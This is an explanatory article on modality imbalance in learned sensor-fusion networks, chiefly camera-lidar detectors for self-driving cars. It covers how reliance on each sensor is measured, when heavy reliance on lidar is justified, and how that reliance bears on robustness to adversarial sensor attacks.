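# Modality imbalance and over-reliance on one sensor in learned fusion networks

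## Background: sensors, fusion networks and joint training

A fusion network is a neural network that combines two or more kinds of input, called modalities, into one prediction. Modalities include camera images, radar returns, sound and the points that a laser scanner (lidar) measures. Self-driving cars use most of these at once. For instance, Waymo's sixth-generation driving system uses cameras, lidar, radar and microphones that pick up sirens (Waymo, 2026). Other fusion networks classify video from pictures and sound, or answer written questions about an image.

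Joint training on two inputs often produces a network that performs worse than the best single-input network, and the joint network can end up using little more than one of its inputs. In principle, adding a sensor should help or at least do no harm, because a two-input network can reproduce any single-input solution. *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (Wang, Tran and Feiszli, 2019) shows this by building a good single-input network into a larger one that receives two inputs. If the final layer's weights mute the second input, the larger network predicts exactly as well as the smaller one.

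Reliance is the degree to which a trained network's output depends on a given modality, and the dominant modality is the one the network relies on most. Modality imbalance occurs when a network relies on one modality and leaves useful information in another unlearned. Lidar usually dominates in detectors that locate cars and pedestrians using both camera and lidar. *CCF* (2026) reports that detectors with separate camera and lidar branches underuse the camera's proposals, both in training and in fusion. *Fusion4CA* (2026) describes excessive reliance on lidar in most detectors of another common design, which merges the sensors' data on a map of the ground. Both papers propose a remedy and so may overstate the problem, but they report it in different architectures.

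### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour, edges and texture. These carry most of a scene's semantics, such as whether a road user is a cyclist or a pedestrian, or whether a traffic light is red or green. An image doesn't measure distance directly, so a network must infer depth from indirect cues. Darkness and glare degrade the image.

Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and builds a point cloud, a list of the three-dimensional positions from which the light bounced back. It supplies its own light, so it works at night. The lidar used for nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, measures up to 1.4 million points a second to within 2 centimetres, at ranges up to 70 metres (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019). Point clouds have no colour and are sparse, especially at long range. They give an object's position very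 accurately but much less information about what the object is.

Radar emits radio waves whose frequency sweeps upward in a "chirp". Comparing the echo with the outgoing signal gives an object's distance and, through the Doppler shift, its speed towards or away from the car. The radars in nuScenes reach 250 metres and measure velocity to within 0.1 kilometres per hour. Their returns are even sparser than lidar's and give less precise positions.

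Weather affects the three sensors unequally. In *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025) rate the camera poor in rain, lidar medium and radar high. In fog, they rate both camera and lidar poor. Because two of the three sensors degrade together in fog, counting sensors overstates how much backup a vehicle has.

### From input to prediction

Most fusion networks have three parts. An encoder for each modality turns raw input into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the encoder has picked out. Fusion layers combine the features. A prediction head then converts the combined features into an answer, such as a class label or a set of boxes around objects. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, with encoders E₁ and E₂, fusion layers G and head H, the whole network computes

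ŷ = H(G(E₁(x₁), E₂(x₂))).

Fusion networks differ in where they merge the modalities. In early fusion, the network merges the raw or nearly raw inputs before it extracts features. In intermediate fusion, each modality passes through its own encoder, and the network merges the resulting features and processes them in further layers. In late fusion, the network keeps the branches separate until the end and merges only their final features or predictions.

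"Late fusion" has two meanings. Wei and colleagues use the term for systems in which each sensor produces its own complete prediction and a final step reconciles them. Engineers can build these systems from separately trained detectors. Wang and colleagues use it for a network that joins its encoders' features just before the classifier and is trained as a whole. Most of the research on modality imbalance concerns this second kind.

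Driving detectors must also combine sensors that describe the world in different coordinates. A camera pixel has a direction but no distance, while a lidar point has a full position in space. One solution is to attach camera features to the lidar points they line up with. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *BEVFusion* that, with a 32-beam lidar, this uses less than 5% of the camera's features and discards the rest. The design of such a detector therefore causes it to underuse its camera even before training.

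Liu and colleagues instead convert both sensors' data to a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. Their camera encoder reduces each of six images to a grid of 32 by 88 features. For each feature, the network estimates the probability of each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of the feature at each distance along the line of sight, scaled by that probability. This produces about two million points for each set of six images. Finally, the network divides the ground into a grid and pools the features in each cell, discarding height. Lidar features need only this last step because they already have positions.

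The two maps now use the same ground grid, so the network can stack them cell by cell. A car may still appear in slightly different places on the two maps, because the network estimates positions from the camera image, whereas the lidar measures them directly. A few convolutional layers compensate for this mismatch by blending each cell with its neighbours. The head then marks the likely centres of objects on the map and predicts the size, heading and velocity of each.

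### Joint training

Training starts from random or previously trained weights and improves them by repeated small corrections. For each training example the network makes a prediction, and a loss function turns the error into a single number. In classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It is about 0.51 when p is 0.6, about 0.11 when p is 0.9, and zero when the network is right and certain. The gradient of the loss states, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

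w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

In joint training, engineers apply this rule to all the encoders and fusion layers at once, using one shared prediction error. Liu and colleagues trained BEVFusion this way, whereas earlier camera–lidar detectors often kept the camera encoder frozen. The error passes back from the output through the fusion layers, where it splits into a correction for each encoder.

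*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a small network in which each of two encoders produces a score for every class and the network adds the scores. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's total score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. Because the total is a sum, both encoders receive the same derivative. If p is 0.6, each receives −0.4, whether the two contributed equally or one supplied nearly all the evidence. Their weight changes still differ, because each encoder multiplies that number by its own local derivatives, but the loss contains no term for how well either encoder could classify the input alone.

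Researchers have several names for what goes wrong here, and the names stress different things:

- *Unimodal bias* is the term in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) for a network that learns from its inputs at different times during joint training. Such a bias can be temporary.
- *Greedy learning* comes from Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*. They call a training process greedy when it yields models that rely on only one modality, which they hypothesise is the one the network learns from fastest.
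- *Modality competition* is Huang and colleagues' name for a contest among encoders during training, in which only some of them acquire good features.
- *Modality laziness* is a statement about encoder quality. Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, froze jointly trained encoders, fitted a simple classifier to each one's features, and found them worse than encoders trained alone.

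Authors often treat terms such as "unimodal bias" and "laziness" as synonyms. This matters only when someone compares results, because a paper on unimodal bias may describe a temporary phase of training, while a paper on laziness may describe a deficit that remains after training ends.

### Scoring a detector

The standard score for object detectors is mean average precision, or mAP. Precision is the share of a detector's reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that it reports. A detector assigns a confidence to each object it reports, and lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but also produces more false alarms. Average precision is the normalised area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds.

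In nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to that of a real object, measured on the ground plane. Caesar and colleagues compute average precision for each of ten object classes at four distance thresholds (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), leaving out the parts of the precision-recall curve where either value is below 10%. The score is the mean of the forty results. On the dataset's validation scenes, BEVFusion reaches 68.5%. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the lidar-only detector CenterPoint reaches 59.6% and the camera-only BEVFormer 41.6%, though these networks differ in more than their sensors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, report 55.0% for StreamPETR, a stronger camera-only detector.

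The nuScenes evaluation leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar signal, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains. A detector is not penalized for missing an object that only the camera could register, so mAP on nuScenes probably understates the value of using the camera well.

### Redundancy as a defence

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a network's input, computed to make the network give a wrong answer. The attacker can use gradients, as in training, but holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient of the error with respect to the input, and changes the input in the direction that raises the error. The result may be faint noise in a digital image or a printed patch on a real car. A single-sensor attack changes one modality's input and leaves the others clean. Many physical attacks are of this type because of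 how the sensors work. For example, a sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so lidar barely registers it.

Fusion appears to protect against attacks. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work in which several modalities provide redundancy against sabotage as well as breakdown and bad weather, and Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, describe fusion as a generally recognised defence before attacking it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, state the underlying assumption that if an attacker cannot corrupt every sensor at once, some possible fusion algorithm can always rely on a clean one to detect or prevent the attack. They therefore design an attack that deceives camera and lidar together.

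The argument shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but a trained network may not implement it. Redundancy protects the network only if it can base its output on the clean sensor. That sensor's data must contain enough information about the object, and the network must have learned to extract that information and to act on it when the other sensor's data conflicts with it.

Even the first requirement holds only in part, because lidar and camera back each other up unevenly, and for many objects not at all. Cao, Jaber and colleagues ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector separately on the nuScenes validation scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 objects. Both found 37.8%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The camera detector therefore found about 63% of the objects the lidar detector found, and the lidar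 detector found about 81% of those the camera detector found. The share found by both also fell with distance, from 70.9% of objects within 10 metres to 19.1% of those beyond 50 metres. These figures probably understate the camera's performance somewhat, because Cao, Jaber and colleagues matched detections by box overlap. Caesar and colleagues had avoided that method because a small position error can reduce the overlap to zero for a pedestrian or a bicycle.

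Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a description of the driving-technology company's own product, similarly distinguishes complementary sensors from redundant ones. Complementary sensors each detect certain elements of the surroundings, which the system merges into a single model, while redundant channels each detect everything and build a full model by themselves. Mobileye developed one vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar, and combines the two. The page is marketing, but the design does ensure that each channel can work alone. Joint training of a fusion network does not ensure this, and under modality imbalance the weaker branch may never have learned to do the job.

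*Modality Equilibrium Matters* (2025) lists greater vulnerability to adversarial attack among the consequences of modality bias. Vulnerability also depends on fragility, a separate property from reliance. Fragility is how far a small change to one modality's input can move that modality's evidence for the correct answer. A network may rely heavily on a lidar branch that is hard to fool and only lightly on a camera branch that a small patch can fool. Which branch is the better target depends on how much the network relies on each, how fragile each is, and how the fusion layers combine them.

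## How reliance on one input is measured

The information that a modality carries about the answer is a property of the data, unlike reliance and fragility, which are properties of a trained network. Researchers usually estimate this information from the accuracy of a network trained on that modality alone. Cao, Jaber and colleagues ran separate camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes, and their results give an estimate of this kind, which varies by object. The camera detector succeeded where the lidar detector failed for 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. Such estimates are lower bounds, since a better detector might extract more information from the same data.

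### Three quantities that come apart

A network can leave information unused even after its encoder has extracted it. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) studies language models fitted with encoders for other modalities. Simple classifiers could still recover non-text information, such as a speaker's identity, from the models' last layer with accuracy well above chance, yet the models failed to use it.

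Networks also rely on inputs that don't help with the task. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026) corrupted the input from two wrist cameras on a robot, which an automatic filter had labelled useless for the task, and left the head camera intact. Deviation in the robot's actions rose by 31.4%, and its success rate fell from 42.3% to 15.5%. If the filter was right, the policy depended on images it did not need.

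The sensor a detector relies on most may not be the one most vulnerable to attack. Suppose a detector adds a lidar score of 4 to a camera score of 1 and reports an object when the total exceeds 2. It relies on lidar, because it still finds the object without the camera (total 4) but misses it without lidar (total 1). Now suppose a small perturbation can lower the lidar score by at most 0.5 but the camera score by up to 4. Attacking lidar leaves a total of at least 4.5, so the detector still finds the object. Attacking the camera can reduce the total to 1, so the detector misses it. The camera is the better target because an attack can lower its score to −3, whereas removing the camera only lowers its score to 0.

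A model's sensitivity to noise in an input also can't be inferred from how informative that input is. In *The More, the Merrier* (2025), the same faint noise on the same test images reduced the accuracy of three models by different amounts. The images were equally informative for all three, so the difference came from the models.

### The conditional utilization rate

Wu and colleagues measure reliance by disconnecting one branch of a trained network from the other. Their network has a branch for each modality, with fusion modules linking the branches at several depths. Each module averages both branches' feature maps over space, passes the resulting vectors through shared layers and computes a factor between 0 and 2 for every feature channel. The branches multiply their features by these factors, so each modality can amplify or suppress the other's features. Each branch makes its own prediction,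 and the network outputs the average of the two.

To isolate a branch, Wu and colleagues replace the vector that arrives from the other modality with its average over the training set. Let A(f₀) be the test accuracy of the branch for modality m₀ when connected, and A(f₀′) its accuracy when cut off. The conditional utilization rate of m₁ given m₀ is the share of accuracy lost:

u(m₁ | m₀) = [A(f₀) − A(f₀′)] / A(f₀).

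One of their networks classified hand gestures from depth video and colour (RGB) video. The rate was 0.63 for depth given RGB and 0.01 for RGB given depth. If both connected branches were 80% accurate, for example, the RGB branch would fall to about 30% without depth, while the depth branch would fall only to about 79% without RGB. The difference between the two rates, which can range from −1 to 1, measures the imbalance. Here it is 0.62.

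Colour's utilization rate may be only 0.01 because the network failed to learn from colour, or because colour adds nothing to what depth already supplies. The rate can't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't by itself establish modality imbalance.

### The greedy learner hypothesis

Wu and colleagues base their explanation of the imbalance on three premises: both modalities are informative about the answer, one is usually more informative than the other, and networks learn from them at different speeds. Training can reduce the RGB branch's error by improving that branch or by improving the fusion layers that bring in evidence from depth. The greedy learner hypothesis is that joint training comes to rely on the modality the network learns from faster and does not go on to learn from the other.

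The hypothesis concerns networks trained on the sum of two losses, one for each branch's prediction, rather than a single loss on the combined output. Giving each branch its own loss evidently doesn't prevent the network from neglecting one input if that input's branch can use information from the other branch through the fusion layers.

The utilization rate requires a finished network and a test set. To monitor training as it runs, Wu and colleagues use a proxy, the conditional learning speed. For any group of weights θ, they measure the effective size of update i as

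μ(θ; i) = ‖G‖² / ‖θ‖²,

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. They divide by the size of the weights because, in networks with normalisation layers, the direction of a weight vector matters and its length doesn't. The conditional learning speed after t steps is then

s(m₁ | m₀; t) = log [ Σ μ(θ₀′; i) / Σ μ(θ₀; i) ],

with both sums running over steps 1 to t. Here θ₀ stands for the weights of the m₀ branch and θ₀′ for the fusion weights that carry m₁ into that branch's prediction. A positive value means that the borrowed route has changed faster than the branch itself.

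They tested the hypothesis on three datasets, varying the learning rate and the random starting weights:

- *Colored MNIST* pairs a coloured image of a handwritten digit with a grey one. Colour is strongly correlated with the digit in the training set but only weakly in the validation set. Networks trained on one input reached 41% from the coloured images and 99% from the grey ones. Wu and colleagues trained 80 joint networks.
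- *ModelNet40* contains 3D objects in 40 categories, shown from the front and the rear. The two views are almost equally informative, at 89% and 88%. They trained 27 joint networks.
- *NVGesture* contains 1,532 clips of hand gestures in 25 classes, in depth and RGB. They trained 60 joint networks.

The average imbalance was about 0.3 in magnitude on Colored MNIST, 0.1 on ModelNet40 and 0.4 on NVGesture. As a control, Wu and colleagues fed both branches the same input. The imbalances were then spread evenly around zero, which rules out a built-in preference for one branch. Differences in learning speed followed nearly the same distributions as differences in utilization. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the weights (L1 regularization) increased the imbalance on ModelNet40.

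The evidence so far is correlational. The balancing algorithm is a better test because it intervenes on learning speed. After one ordinary epoch, it compares the two branches' speeds. Whenever the gap exceeds a set tolerance, it takes several re-balancing steps (five in the main experiments). In these steps it holds the lagging branch's channel factors at their recent averages, so the branch gets no new information from the other one and has to reduce its error through its own weights. A simpler variant chooses at random between ordinary steps and re-balancing steps for either branch.

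Test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, was as follows:

| Training | Colored MNIST | ModelNet40 | NVGesture, from scratch | NVGesture, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input | 99.1 | 89.3 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| Ordinary joint training | 45.3 | 90.1 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Random re-balancing | 74.1 | 91.4 | 79.9 | 82.6 |
| Guided re-balancing | 91.0 | 91.4 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

The only large gain was on Colored MNIST, a dataset designed so that relying on the wrong input lowers accuracy. Even there, the balanced network did worse than predictions from the grey image alone, because its output still averaged in the coloured branch's prediction. The guided algorithm gained 1.3 points on ModelNet40. Its gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points on NVGesture were smaller than the variation between runs.

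The algorithm reduced imbalance from about 0.1 to zero on ModelNet40 and from 0.4 to 0.3 on NVGesture, which supports the claim that learning speed affects reliance. But the random variant reduced imbalance on NVGesture further, to 0.1, and was no more accurate than the guided one, so reducing imbalance doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

### Removing, corrupting or swapping an input

Wu and colleagues' method requires access to the fusion layers. A cruder test replaces a whole modality with zeros and measures how far accuracy falls. But a black image or an empty lidar scan may be unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy can collapse either because the network relied on the missing information or because the strange input produced strange features. The average vector used in the conditional utilization rate is a less extreme substitute, though an average of many examples may not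 resemble any of them.

The choice of substitute affects some measurements more than others. *Regularizing modality contribution drift in multimodal continual learning* (2026) scores how far the modalities' contributions shift as a network learns new tasks. For the same audio-visual network, the score was 0.779 when zeros replaced the missing features, 0.812 with an average and 0.864 with the features of a fixed reference sample. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found almost no difference between substitutes in a three-modality model that predicts brain activity. Replacing an input with its average and replacing it with material from another episode identified the same dominant modality in 98.2% of brain regions. The results may have agreed because the study removed only the content of the input elements and kept their number, position and timing. Trying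 two substitutes takes little extra work, and a large disagreement between them suggests that the probe is affected by something other than reliance.

Adding noise to an input is a worse way to measure reliance on it. If a network depends heavily on an encoder that filters noise well, accuracy hardly changes and the modality looks unimportant. A brittle encoder that contributes little to the output can produce a larger drop. The test therefore mixes reliance with fragility, and random noise doesn't fully measure fragility either, because an attacker would choose the most damaging perturbation. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) runs separate tests that withhold parts of the input, to distinguish reliance from robustness to corruption.

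Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, avoid artificial inputs by replacing one modality with the same modality from a randomly chosen test example. Their score is the resulting drop in accuracy, divided either by the model's original accuracy or by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. They found that newer, more accurate models for answering questions about images tended to rely on the images less than earlier models did.

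Each swapped input is real, but the resulting pair may be impossible, such as images of one street with a lidar scan of another. The substitute can also be evidence for a wrong answer, so a swap tests how the network handles conflicting as well as missing information. Some swaps change nothing relevant to the answer. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, separated swaps within a class from swaps between classes on tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. For one network, swapping the text within a class reduced accuracy by essentially nothing, while swapping it between classes reduced accuracy by 97%. The ordinary score, which mixes both kinds of swap, was 65%, about what one would expect if a third of random swaps land in the same class. A reader could mistake that 65% for partial reliance on text, although the network used almost nothing else.

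### Shapley attribution

Removing one modality at a time gives odd results when modalities overlap or are useful only together. Suppose a network does a yes-or-no task in which guessing is right half the time. If two inputs are identical and the network reaches 90% accuracy with either, removing one doesn't lower accuracy, so both look unused. If the answer is "yes" exactly when two binary inputs differ, neither input helps alone. Removing either one lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, so the two drops add up to 100 points, twice the network's advantage over guessing.

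Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit by averaging over the orders in which the inputs could arrive. For two modalities,

φ₁ = ½[v(1,2) − v(2)] + ½[v(1) − v(∅)],

where v is the accuracy with the listed modalities present and v(∅) the accuracy with none. Each identical copy now receives 20 points, and each half of the "differ" task receives 25. The credits always add up to the total gain. The cost is that the number of combinations doubles with every added modality.

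Shapley values depend on the values used to replace a missing input. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, hid costly test results from a model that predicts the onset of Alzheimer's disease and replaced them in five ways. Between 12% and 23% of the credit went to tests whose results the model had never received, which Kamalov calls phantom attribution. The model's output may well have depended on the replacement values, so the credit can fairly measure reliance on an input even when it is useless for measuring what that input reveals about the patient.

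Uneven classes also distort the scores. On a sentiment dataset where always answering "positive" is right 71% of the time, Hu and colleagues' networks reached about 80% accuracy. Audio scored almost zero and text only 10–12%. Text alone reached 80% accuracy, so its low score reflects how little the networks could improve on always answering "positive".

A drop in credit is also hard to interpret. In *Merit* (2026), which combines brain recordings with gaze, head movement and other streams, the recordings added 0.19 to accuracy when used alone but received a credit of only 0.10 in one joint network. The other streams may have kept the network from learning to use the recordings during training, or they may carry some of the same information.

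In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) separate these possibilities by estimating how much information is unique to each modality, how much both share and how much arises only from combining them. But their final contribution score uses only the unique parts, which are both zero in the "differ" task, so the score is undefined there.

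For driving networks, Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, propose an alternative that takes less computation. They run the network once on both sensors and record how each nonlinear unit responds. They then fix those responses, which makes the network linear, and pass each sensor's data through it separately. The camera part, the radar part and a remainder term add up exactly to the original output. When they replaced the radar data with an unrelated sample, the radar part changed almost completely (its correlation with its former value was 0.05) and the camera part did not change. With ordinary Shapley attribution, the camera part's correlation with its former value was only 0.69, although the image was the same.

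The comparison somewhat favors the new method. Its camera part stays constant largely because the method keeps the network fixed in the state recorded on the original pair. Shapley credit shifts because it includes a share of the interaction between the sensors, and that interaction may be real. In the linear version, some of the interaction goes into the remainder, which could be enough to detect some vehicles on its own.

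### Testing an encoder alone

The remaining probe bypasses the fusion layers. It is a simple classifier fitted to one encoder's features, which Du and colleagues used to test for modality laziness. In *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026) fit these classifiers repeatedly during training, without letting the classifiers' errors alter the encoders. They call the difference between the best and worst encoders' scores the utilization gap. The name is misleading because the probe measures how good the features are and, as Vo and colleagues stress, is independent of the weight the fusion layers give them. An encoder with good features scores well even if the network doesn't use them. The probe is better suited to finding out whether training has left an encoder underdeveloped, which the conditional utilization rate can't establish.

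Few of these measures have been tested on a case with a known answer. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a case by pairing an image of a coloured digit with a text containing an independently chosen number. They trained one classifier to report the digit and another to report the number, so they knew which modality each had to use. Their own attribution method, which compares each input with a generated alternative that changes the prediction, identified the right modality every time. The test is an easy one because the other input didn't help either classifier with its task. Most real fusion networks rely partly on each input, and for them the choice of measure can change the answer.

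## When leaning on one sensor is justified

A network can rely almost entirely on lidar even when its training has no flaws. If one sensor is much more precise than the other, relying on both equally would make the network's predictions worse.

### The inverse-variance rule

Suppose a lidar and a camera both measure the distance to a parked car. Lidar's typical error (its standard deviation, σ) is 0.1 m and the camera's is 1 m. Neither sensor reads systematically high or low, and their errors are independent. A simple fusion rule takes a weighted average, with weight w on lidar and 1 − w on the camera. The variance of the result, which is its average squared error, is

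V(w) = w²σ_L² + (1 − w)²σ_C².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight for lidar:

w = σ_C² / (σ_L² + σ_C²) = 1 / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.99.

Lidar gets a weight of 0.99 and the camera gets 0.01. Each weight is proportional to one divided by the sensor's variance, so a tenfold difference in error becomes a hundredfold difference in weight. The combined estimate has a typical error of just under 0.1 m, barely better than lidar alone. Equal weights would give an error of 0.5 m, five times that of lidar alone.

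Human perception follows a similar rule. According to *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs*, people who judge an object's size by sight and touch use weights close to these. Sight usually dominates hearing when people locate a sound, but *Crossmodal plasticity and hearing capabilities following blindness* describes an experiment in which blurring the visual stimulus made sounds bias visual judgments instead. A dominant sense can also mislead people. Ege, Haukes and colleagues (2026) asked listeners to point at a sound and ignore a light 10° to its right, but the listeners' responses still shifted about 63% of the way towards the light (*Broad generalisation of the ventriloquism aftereffect across sound frequencies*).

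### Average accuracy and the worst case

If an attacker adds 2 m to the lidar reading, the estimate moves by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 m. The same false shift in the camera reading moves it by 0.02 m. These weights give the best possible average accuracy, but they leave lidar as a single point of failure.

Moving weight to the camera reduces the damage from a lidar attack but makes the estimate less accurate the rest of the time:

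| Weight on lidar | Typical error without attack | Effect of a 2 m lidar shift | Effect of a 2 m camera shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 m | 1.98 m | 0.02 m |
| 0.80 | 0.22 m | 1.60 m | 0.40 m |
| 0.50 | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |

Equal weights minimise the larger of the two shifts. They don't help against an attacker who can report any distance, because one bad reading is enough to ruin a linear estimate (Han, Mo and Xie, 2016, *Towards a Unified Resilience Analysis*). With three sensors, no single false reading can move the median arbitrarily far.

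Han and colleagues generalise this by treating each sensor as exerting a pull on the estimate. The estimate stays within bounds if each pull has a limit and the combined pull of the sensors under attack is weaker than that of the rest. In one of their examples, the first of three sensors pulls three times as hard as each of the others, so it outweighs the other two combined and alone sets the estimate.

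Two sensors can't meet this condition if the attacker may choose either one, since each would need to have less influence than the other. When two distance readings conflict, it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which is false. A camera–lidar detector can also use other evidence, such as the object's shape or its position a moment earlier, but only if it has learned to do so.

Resilience can also reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues tested an estimator that treats small disagreements as ordinary least squares does but limits the influence of large ones. Adjusting the limit to reduce error under attack increases error in normal operation, and vice versa. On a simulated electricity grid with 34 meters, the estimator withstood false readings from any one meter, but false readings from 29 of the 561 possible pairs could defeat it.

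The two inputs to a fusion network also share information, and clean data doesn't determine which input the network learns to take it from. In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) analyse a linear model in which each input has some private information and both contain a shared component. The model can take the shared component from either input, or from both in any proportion, and still make no errors on clean data. If it takes nearly all of the shared component from one input, noise in that input increases its error far more than noise in the other.

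For example, suppose the correct weights are 1 on the first input's private information, 2 on the second's and 2 on the shared component, and the noise in every component has variance 1. When noise affects both inputs at once, splitting the shared weight equally, 1 and 1, is best and gives a squared error of 7. With the same split, noise in only the first input gives an error of 2, and noise in only the second gives 5. A split of 1.75 and 0.25 brings both single-input errors to about 4.1 but raises the error with noise in both to about 8.1. The larger of the two single-input errors is lowest when the model takes most of the shared information from the first input, which has less private information.

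### Weights that change with conditions

Some detectors weight their sensors separately at each place on the map. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera–lidar detector that predicts a variance for each sensor in every half-metre cell. The detector divides each sensor's features by that variance and also applies a learned gate, which depends on quantities such as lidar point density and distance. The variance predictions are trained jointly with the rest of the network, and if they underestimate one sensor's error, that sensor gets too much weight.

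Even with accurate variances, the fused estimate is still vulnerable to errors in whichever sensor has the most weight. If lidar's error in the earlier example rises to 3 m on some stretch of road, the best weights become 0.1 for lidar and 0.9 for the camera, and a false shift of 2 m in the camera reading moves the estimate by 1.8 m.

*Drift with Devil* (2020) demonstrated an effect of this kind in systems that estimate a car's own position by combining GPS, lidar and motion sensors. Fusion generally made false GPS signals less effective, but during some periods they could take over the position estimate. The attacker watches for such a period, then increases the false GPS shift exponentially. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, explains that GPS becomes dominant when the estimates from both lidar and the motion sensors are uncertain.

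### Justified and excess reliance

Reliance on one sensor is justified to the extent that it matches how reliable the sensors are for the task. Reliance beyond that is excess and points to a fault in training or design. Justified reliance is not a fault, but it can still be a security problem.

Two audio-visual datasets illustrate the difference. CREMA-D contains clips of actors expressing emotions, and AVE contains events such as a person might both see and hear, in 28 classes. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, report these accuracies in per cent:

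| Training | CREMA-D | AVE |
|---|---|---|
| Audio alone | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| Images alone | 62.2 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary joint training | 58.8 | 66.2 |
| Three methods that balance the modalities | 64.3–67.2 | 63.6–65.6 |

On CREMA-D, images are the better input, but the joint network's audio branch outperforms its image branch, and the network does worse than images alone. It relies too much on audio, and balancing helps. On AVE, audio alone is twice as accurate as images alone, so strong reliance on audio is justified. Balancing lowered accuracy there by only 0.5 to 2.5 points, but it did so with all three methods.

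It is harder to determine how much reliance is justified. Wei and colleagues derive the inverse-variance rule for a classifier that adds its branches' scores, ignoring any correlation between the branches' errors. They estimate a branch's variance from how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. By that measure, the joint network trained on CREMA-D should rely on audio even more, and accuracy did rise when they multiplied the audio branch's gradient by five.

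*PDMP* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same team, ranks the modalities by the accuracy of separately trained networks. This ranking favours images on CREMA-D, and accuracy peaked when the audio scores were 0.71 times as large as the image scores. The two measures probably give different results because the earlier one evaluates encoders that joint training has already shaped. An undertrained image encoder makes uncertain predictions, so it looks unreliable. Separately trained networks avoid this circularity, so they are the better standard for deciding whether reliance on one sensor is excessive.

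Ranking the modalities doesn't determine how unequal their weights should be. *PDMP* argues that the weights should be proportional to the information each modality carries about the answer, but this fails in the distance example. If the car's true distance varies by about 10 m from scene to scene and everything is normally distributed, lidar carries about 6.6 bits and the camera 3.3. Weighting them two to one, as the rule implies, would give a typical error of 0.34 m instead of 0.10 m. The training method in *PDMP* uses only the ranking, and the ranking is correct here.

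### Where cameras and lidar each succeed

For driving, the most detailed evidence on justified reliance comes from the comparison of separate camera and lidar detectors (StreamPETR and TransFusion-L) by Cao, Jaber and colleagues. Besides the nuScenes objects, they labelled about 191,000 from the Waymo dataset and about 19,000 from KITTI, an older driving dataset with only a front view, which makes about 0.4 million in all. Broken down by class and distance, the nuScenes results in per cent of objects were:

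| Objects | Camera only | Lidar only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6 | 22.4 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Traffic cones | 16.8 | 14.3 | 30.2 | 38.7 |
| Bicycles | 14.2 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 46.0 |
| Pedestrians | 13.7 | 20.8 | 28.4 | 37.1 |
| Cars | 5.3 | 19.6 | 52.1 | 23.0 |
| Trucks | 2.9 | 24.2 | 46.5 | 26.4 |
| 0–10 m away | 10.4 | 13.5 | 70.9 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 m | 11.3 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 19.7 |
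| 30–50 m | 7.7 | 26.9 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 m | 3.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 58.3 |

Lidar has the advantage overall, so a detector that relies on it more than on the camera isn't necessarily flawed. The advantage is large for trucks but reverses for traffic cones. The camera alone found cones nearly six times as often as it found trucks. A cone returns few laser points, while a truck's large surface returns some even from far away. A network that gave lidar the same heavy weight everywhere would rely on it too much for cones.

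The share of camera-only detections peaks at 10–30 m. Cao and colleagues suggest that lidar points have thinned out at this range while the image still shows small objects clearly, and they present the result as a challenge to the assumption that lidar dominates at close range. But the peak is only 0.9 percentage points above the share within 10 m, and lidar-only detections are twice as common as camera-only ones at 10–30 m.

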